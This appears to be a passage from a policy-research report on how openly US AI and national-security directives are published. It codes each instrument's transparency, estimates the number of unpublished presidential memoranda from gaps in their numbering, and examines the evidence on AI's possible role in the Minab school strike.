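Court filings are good evidence because people can be punished for lying in sworn statements. Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the public would probably not have seen the four-page memo behind the supply chain designation. But each side files what helps its case, and a rule that nobody can afford to challenge in court leaves no court record.

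Securities filings also give researchers partial information. Their figures are usually reliable because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Palantir reported about $1.2 billion in revenue from the US government for 2024, but it has warned investors that it can't describe some of its classified work. Its filings therefore show roughly how much the government pays it, but not everything the government pays for.

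Company announcements are much faster, but a company has little reason to announce a secret rule that costs it nothing. The phone companies, for example, stayed silent about the NSA's surveillance for years.

Leaked memos are fast too, and they often contain the wording of an order. For example, Vincent published the 30 November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command two days later. It told staff to discuss new legal powers with Congress by 31 December and added that if Congress did not pass legislation, the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Members of Congress therefore know before negotiations start that the department has an alternative in mind.

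A leaker chooses which memos to release and may leave out a later one that changed the plan. Researchers can partly check for this by using the dates in the leaked memo. Officials are due to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and if they do so on time, that will be some evidence that the leaked schedule was still in force.

| Source | Finding | Time until public |
|---|---|---|
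| Company announcement | Export letter to Anthropic | Same day |
| Leaked memo | Trial of AI for classification decisions | 2 days |
| Leaked memo | Alternative to new legislation for the drone command | 2 days |
| Court filing | Memo behind Anthropic's designation | Weeks |
| AI inventory | Supplier of Mobile Fortify | About 8 months |
| FOIA lawsuit | Federal commission's slides on Chinese AI | About a year |
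| Inspector general | Review of AI adoption at the NSA | Not published |

Announcements and leaks are the fastest sources, but the people who release them also have the most freedom to choose what to reveal. A researcher who relied only on these sources would learn a lot about disputes between companies and officials but very little about rules that suited both.

### Five questions to ask of each instrument

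"How much is secret?" is too vague to answer, partly because the same document can be open in one respect and closed in another. A more useful method is to ask the same five yes-or-no questions about each directive, order or letter:

1. *Existence.* Has the government confirmed it, or has somebody authenticated a copy?
2. *Text.* Can anyone read the main document?
3. *Operative test.* Could an outsider use public material to predict how officials should decide most cases?
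4. *Outcomes.* Does the public know what officials decided, at least in total?
5. *Delivery to Congress.* Does a statute require officials to tell Congress about the instrument, or about changes and exceptions to it?

The fifth question is about statutes because a President can cancel an earlier President's instruction, as Trump did with Biden's order to report AI waivers.

A researcher also needs the texts side by side. AGORA's database is convenient for this, but its summaries can be incomplete. The summary of EO 14409 in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) is machine-generated and carries a warning that no editor has reviewed it. It mentions the classified benchmark but omits the voluntary framework and the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, both of which are in the full text below it. Someone who coded the order from the summary would miss the part that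 matters most to AI companies. AGORA also copies only public documents, so it can't help estimate how many unpublished ones exist.

The codes below describe the position in early December 2026. NSM-25 is coded together with its framework, as both stood before Trump rescinded them.

| Instrument | Existence | Text | Operative test | Outcomes | Delivery to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 and its framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
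| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EO 14409 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Framework under EO 14409 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Export letter of 12 June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2023 weapons directive (3000.09) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

NSM-25 rates a yes on whether outsiders can see its operative test, because Biden's framework listed the banned uses and the checks required for risky ones. An outsider could learn from it, for example, that an agency must not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. NSPM-11 rates a no because its public text sets no minimum standard, and the governance policy that might set one has not been found.

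The full text of the June letter is not public, and nobody outside the government knows what would make Commerce send another one, but everyone could see the outcome when Anthropic's models went offline and came back. Anyone can read in the weapons directive which weapons need a review by senior officials, but the department doesn't publish the results of those reviews.

Only the weapons directive gets a yes in the last column, because of the laws on reporting changes and waivers.

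Other coders could reasonably disagree with four of the codes. NSM-25 and NSPM-11 get a yes for text, although each provides for a classified annex. Biden's framework let department heads add secret items to its lists, so its public test may have been incomplete. The weapons directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague enough that a stricter coder would probably enter a no for its operative test. The six instruments have 14 yeses out of 30 on the generous reading and 10 on the strict one. Reporting both totals is better than choosing one, and having two people code the documents separately and publish their disagreements would be better still.

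The annexes can also have their own rows. Biden's annex would be marked yes for existence and no for everything else. NSPM-11's annex would not be marked yes even for existence, because the memorandum only ordered someone to write it.

The pattern across a row is more informative than its total. NSPM-11 and the June letter both have two yeses, but a voter can quote NSPM-11 and can only describe what the letter did. Each code also needs a date, since one leak or lawsuit could suddenly change several of them.

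### What the missing numbers reveal

These questions work only for instruments that somebody has heard of. For the rest, the main clue is the numbering of the directives.

In October 2025 EPIC found that Trump had published seven of the first eight memoranda of his second term, all except number 6. The White House then published numbers 11 and 12 in June 2026. On 20 August it published *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), whose number, 17, appears in its web address. Ten of at least 17 memoranda are therefore public, and numbers 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15 and 16 are not.

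One of the missing numbers probably belongs to a public document. The 12 August memorandum on hacking criminal groups has no number in its public text, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), calls it a National Security Presidential Memorandum. Trump signed it after number 12 and before number 17, so if the numbers follow the dates, it must be number 13, 14, 15 or 16. In 2017, the White House also published a memorandum on Cuba without a number, and an official later confirmed that it was NSPM-5, according to FAS's *Still No Classified Trump Presidential Directives*.

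This leaves six memorandum numbers with no known text. Seven of the first eight memoranda are public, but only four of the next nine are, counting the August one. Trump may be keeping more of his directives secret than he did in 2025. But the sample is small, and a directive that hasn't been found isn't necessarily secret.

FAS's *Trump Broadcasts His National Security Directives* reports that presidents have been inconsistent about publishing even unclassified directives. George W. Bush's first directive became public only because someone anonymously posted a copy, and an official in Obama's White House tried and failed to get permission to publish a list of the unclassified ones. Searching by title can also miss published directives. The American Presidency Project, an online archive, lists NSPM-4, the directive on sealing the southern border, as a "Memorandum".

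Biden's series also has gaps. The FAS list runs to 25 but has no entry for numbers 5, 6, 9, 13, 17 or 21. One memorandum on the list has no number and presumably fills one of these gaps, so about five of the 25 are unaccounted for. FAS put a question mark after the number of the AI memorandum, which Trump's staff later called NSM-25 in the document that rescinded it.

A gap in the series shows that a number is missing below the highest one seen. It can't show how many directives came after that. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians had a similar problem with German tanks, and estimated total production from the serial numbers on the ones they captured. Their formula was:

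N = m + m/k − 1

Here m is the highest number seen, k is how many numbers have been seen, and N is the estimated total. The number of unseen memoranda above the highest number seen is probably about the same as the average gap below it. Ten of the first 17 memoranda have been seen, so seven are missing, and the average gap is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Adding this to 17 gives an estimate of 17.7. If the August memorandum counts as an eleventh sighting, the estimate is about 17.5.

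The total could be somewhat higher, because the memoranda with the highest numbers may have stayed secret by chance. If Trump had issued 21 memoranda and ten of them had come to light at random, there would be about a 5.5 percent chance that none of the ten had a number above 17. With 22, the chance would be 3 percent. The usual 5 percent cut-off therefore gives a range of 17 to 21.

This estimate assumes that every directive is equally likely to become public. The same assumption was roughly true of tanks, because an army captures whichever tanks it comes across, but presidents choose which directives to publish. If Trump published every directive on space and none on intelligence, and his last five were all about intelligence, the highest public number would still be 17 and the formula would still give 17.7. Newer directives are also less likely than older ones to have become public.

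Trump's first term shows how far off the estimate can be. The FAS list for that term has twelve memoranda with both a number and a date before 2021, and the highest is number 20, from August 2019. The formula gives 20 + 20/12 − 1, or about 21. But Trump signed number 28 on 13 January 2021, so unless he had signed several others earlier that month, the total at the end of 2020 was close to 27. The final total was 36, according to EPIC, and most of those were still not public in October 2025.

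A second estimate uses the pace of issue and doesn't depend on directives being published at random. Trump reached number 17 exactly 19 months into his second term, an average of about 0.9 directives a month. At that rate, he would have issued 20 by early December 2026. But numbers 13 to 17 all came within ten weeks of number 12, and at that pace the total would be about 25.

There are at least 17 directives, probably around 20 and possibly 25. The number without a public text is more uncertain. The best estimate for the first 17 is six, but it could be as low as one if only number 6 is really unpublished and the other five are public somewhere without a number. For the whole series, it could be as high as 14 if there are 25 directives and none after number 17 is public. Reporting a single figure, such as "six secret directives", would suggest that somebody had confirmed that all six exist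 and are secret.

### Why a count does not measure consequence

The percentage of directives that a President publishes can be a misleading measure of openness because it counts every directive equally. NSPM-8, which Trump signed during the October 2025 government shutdown so that soldiers would still be paid, counts as much as the memorandum he signed ten months later that lets private companies break into foreign computers. A President who published 19 harmless directives and withheld one that changed the rules for killing people would score 95 percent.

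Counting released pages is an even worse way to measure openness. If the Defense Department's AI system cleared ten million pages of its backlog for release, the department would look much more open, even though a one-page rule about strikes might still be secret. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the vast majority of the department's information probably isn't very sensitive, so large releases are likely to consist mostly of documents that few people needed to see.

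Publishing the count, the five codes and a short list of the effects on people, and letting readers decide which matter, is more transparent than giving each directive a weight, with more points for rules about lethal force and fewer for military pay. Nobody can weigh a directive without knowing its subject. The weights for the others would be matters of opinion, and combining them into one number would hide that.

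Researchers can also work backwards from a decision with serious consequences to the rule that governed it. They would start with a strike, a blocked export or a delayed model and ask which instrument applied, whether anyone could read it and whether officials had followed it. This keeps attention on cases where somebody was harmed, but it finds only decisions with visible effects, so it would miss secret surveillance.

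### The Minab school strike

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the Defense Department had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Outsiders therefore have to rely on press reports and the statements of two companies.

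| Question | Public evidence by late November 2026 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the strike kill children at a school? | Yes, about 120 | The exact number would need a full list of victims |
| Did the military use Maven in the war? | Yes, reportedly for more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Already well supported |
| Did Maven recommend this target? | Not established | The system's logs |
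| Did Claude contribute? | Maven reportedly ran it; Anthropic's chief executive did not know | Logs of what Claude was asked and answered |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Press reports citing American officials | The target file and the dates of its images |
| Did anyone ignore a warning? | Press reports citing American officials | Messages and interviews |
| Did officers break a rule? | Not established | The rules in force and the approval record |

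The officials whom reporters cite also blame over-reliance on AI. They may well be right, since they could have seen the file. But an official might prefer to blame software, or another office, for a mistake that they or their own office made. Several news stories that rely on the same few officials should count as one piece of evidence.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true because the software worked properly or because the evidence is classified, and Palantir has an interest in the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reported that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His claim not to know is believable, because Judge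 Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. That finding also means that asking the developer is a poor substitute for seeing the military's records.

"Over-reliance on AI" covers several different failures. Maven might have recommended the school because someone had given it an old database, in which case a human analyst with the same database could have made the same mistake. It might have misread a recent image. Or it might have flagged the target as doubtful, and a hurried officer dismissed the warning. The first calls for better data, the second for better testing and the third for a rule on what officers must check. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the military was striking one about every 86 seconds. That pace is a reason to ask how long anyone spent on the school, but the average doesn't show this because many officers can work at once.

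Outsiders can test some of this without the department's help. Dated satellite images could show when the building became recognisable as a school. If that was years before the strike, better information was available, whatever the target file contained. But images can't show what an officer saw on a screen, or whether an AI system had put it there.

A responsible estimate of AI's part in the deaths therefore has to range from none to decisive. Calling it a contributing factor as a compromise would be wrong, because no public evidence supports that answer over the other two. Researchers can say with more confidence that the military was using AI to help choose targets at great speed, and that officials reportedly blamed AI in part.

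Outside researchers can identify the rules more easily than the facts, because they can use documents that were public at the time. Directive 3000.09 probably did not apply to Maven, which only recommends targets. But Trump did not rescind Biden's framework until 5 June, more than three months after the war began. If the strike took place before then, the framework's limit on casualty estimates and its checks on high-impact uses still formally applied.

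Investigators, members of Congress and reporters can therefore ask whether the department treated Maven as a high-impact use, whether it had tested the version that ran in February, and whether its chief AI officer had waived any of the checks. The framework required departments to publish a yearly count of such waivers, so a request for that number should be among the more likely to succeed. If a similar strike happened under NSPM-11, nobody outside the government could ask equally precise questions until the new governance policy became public.
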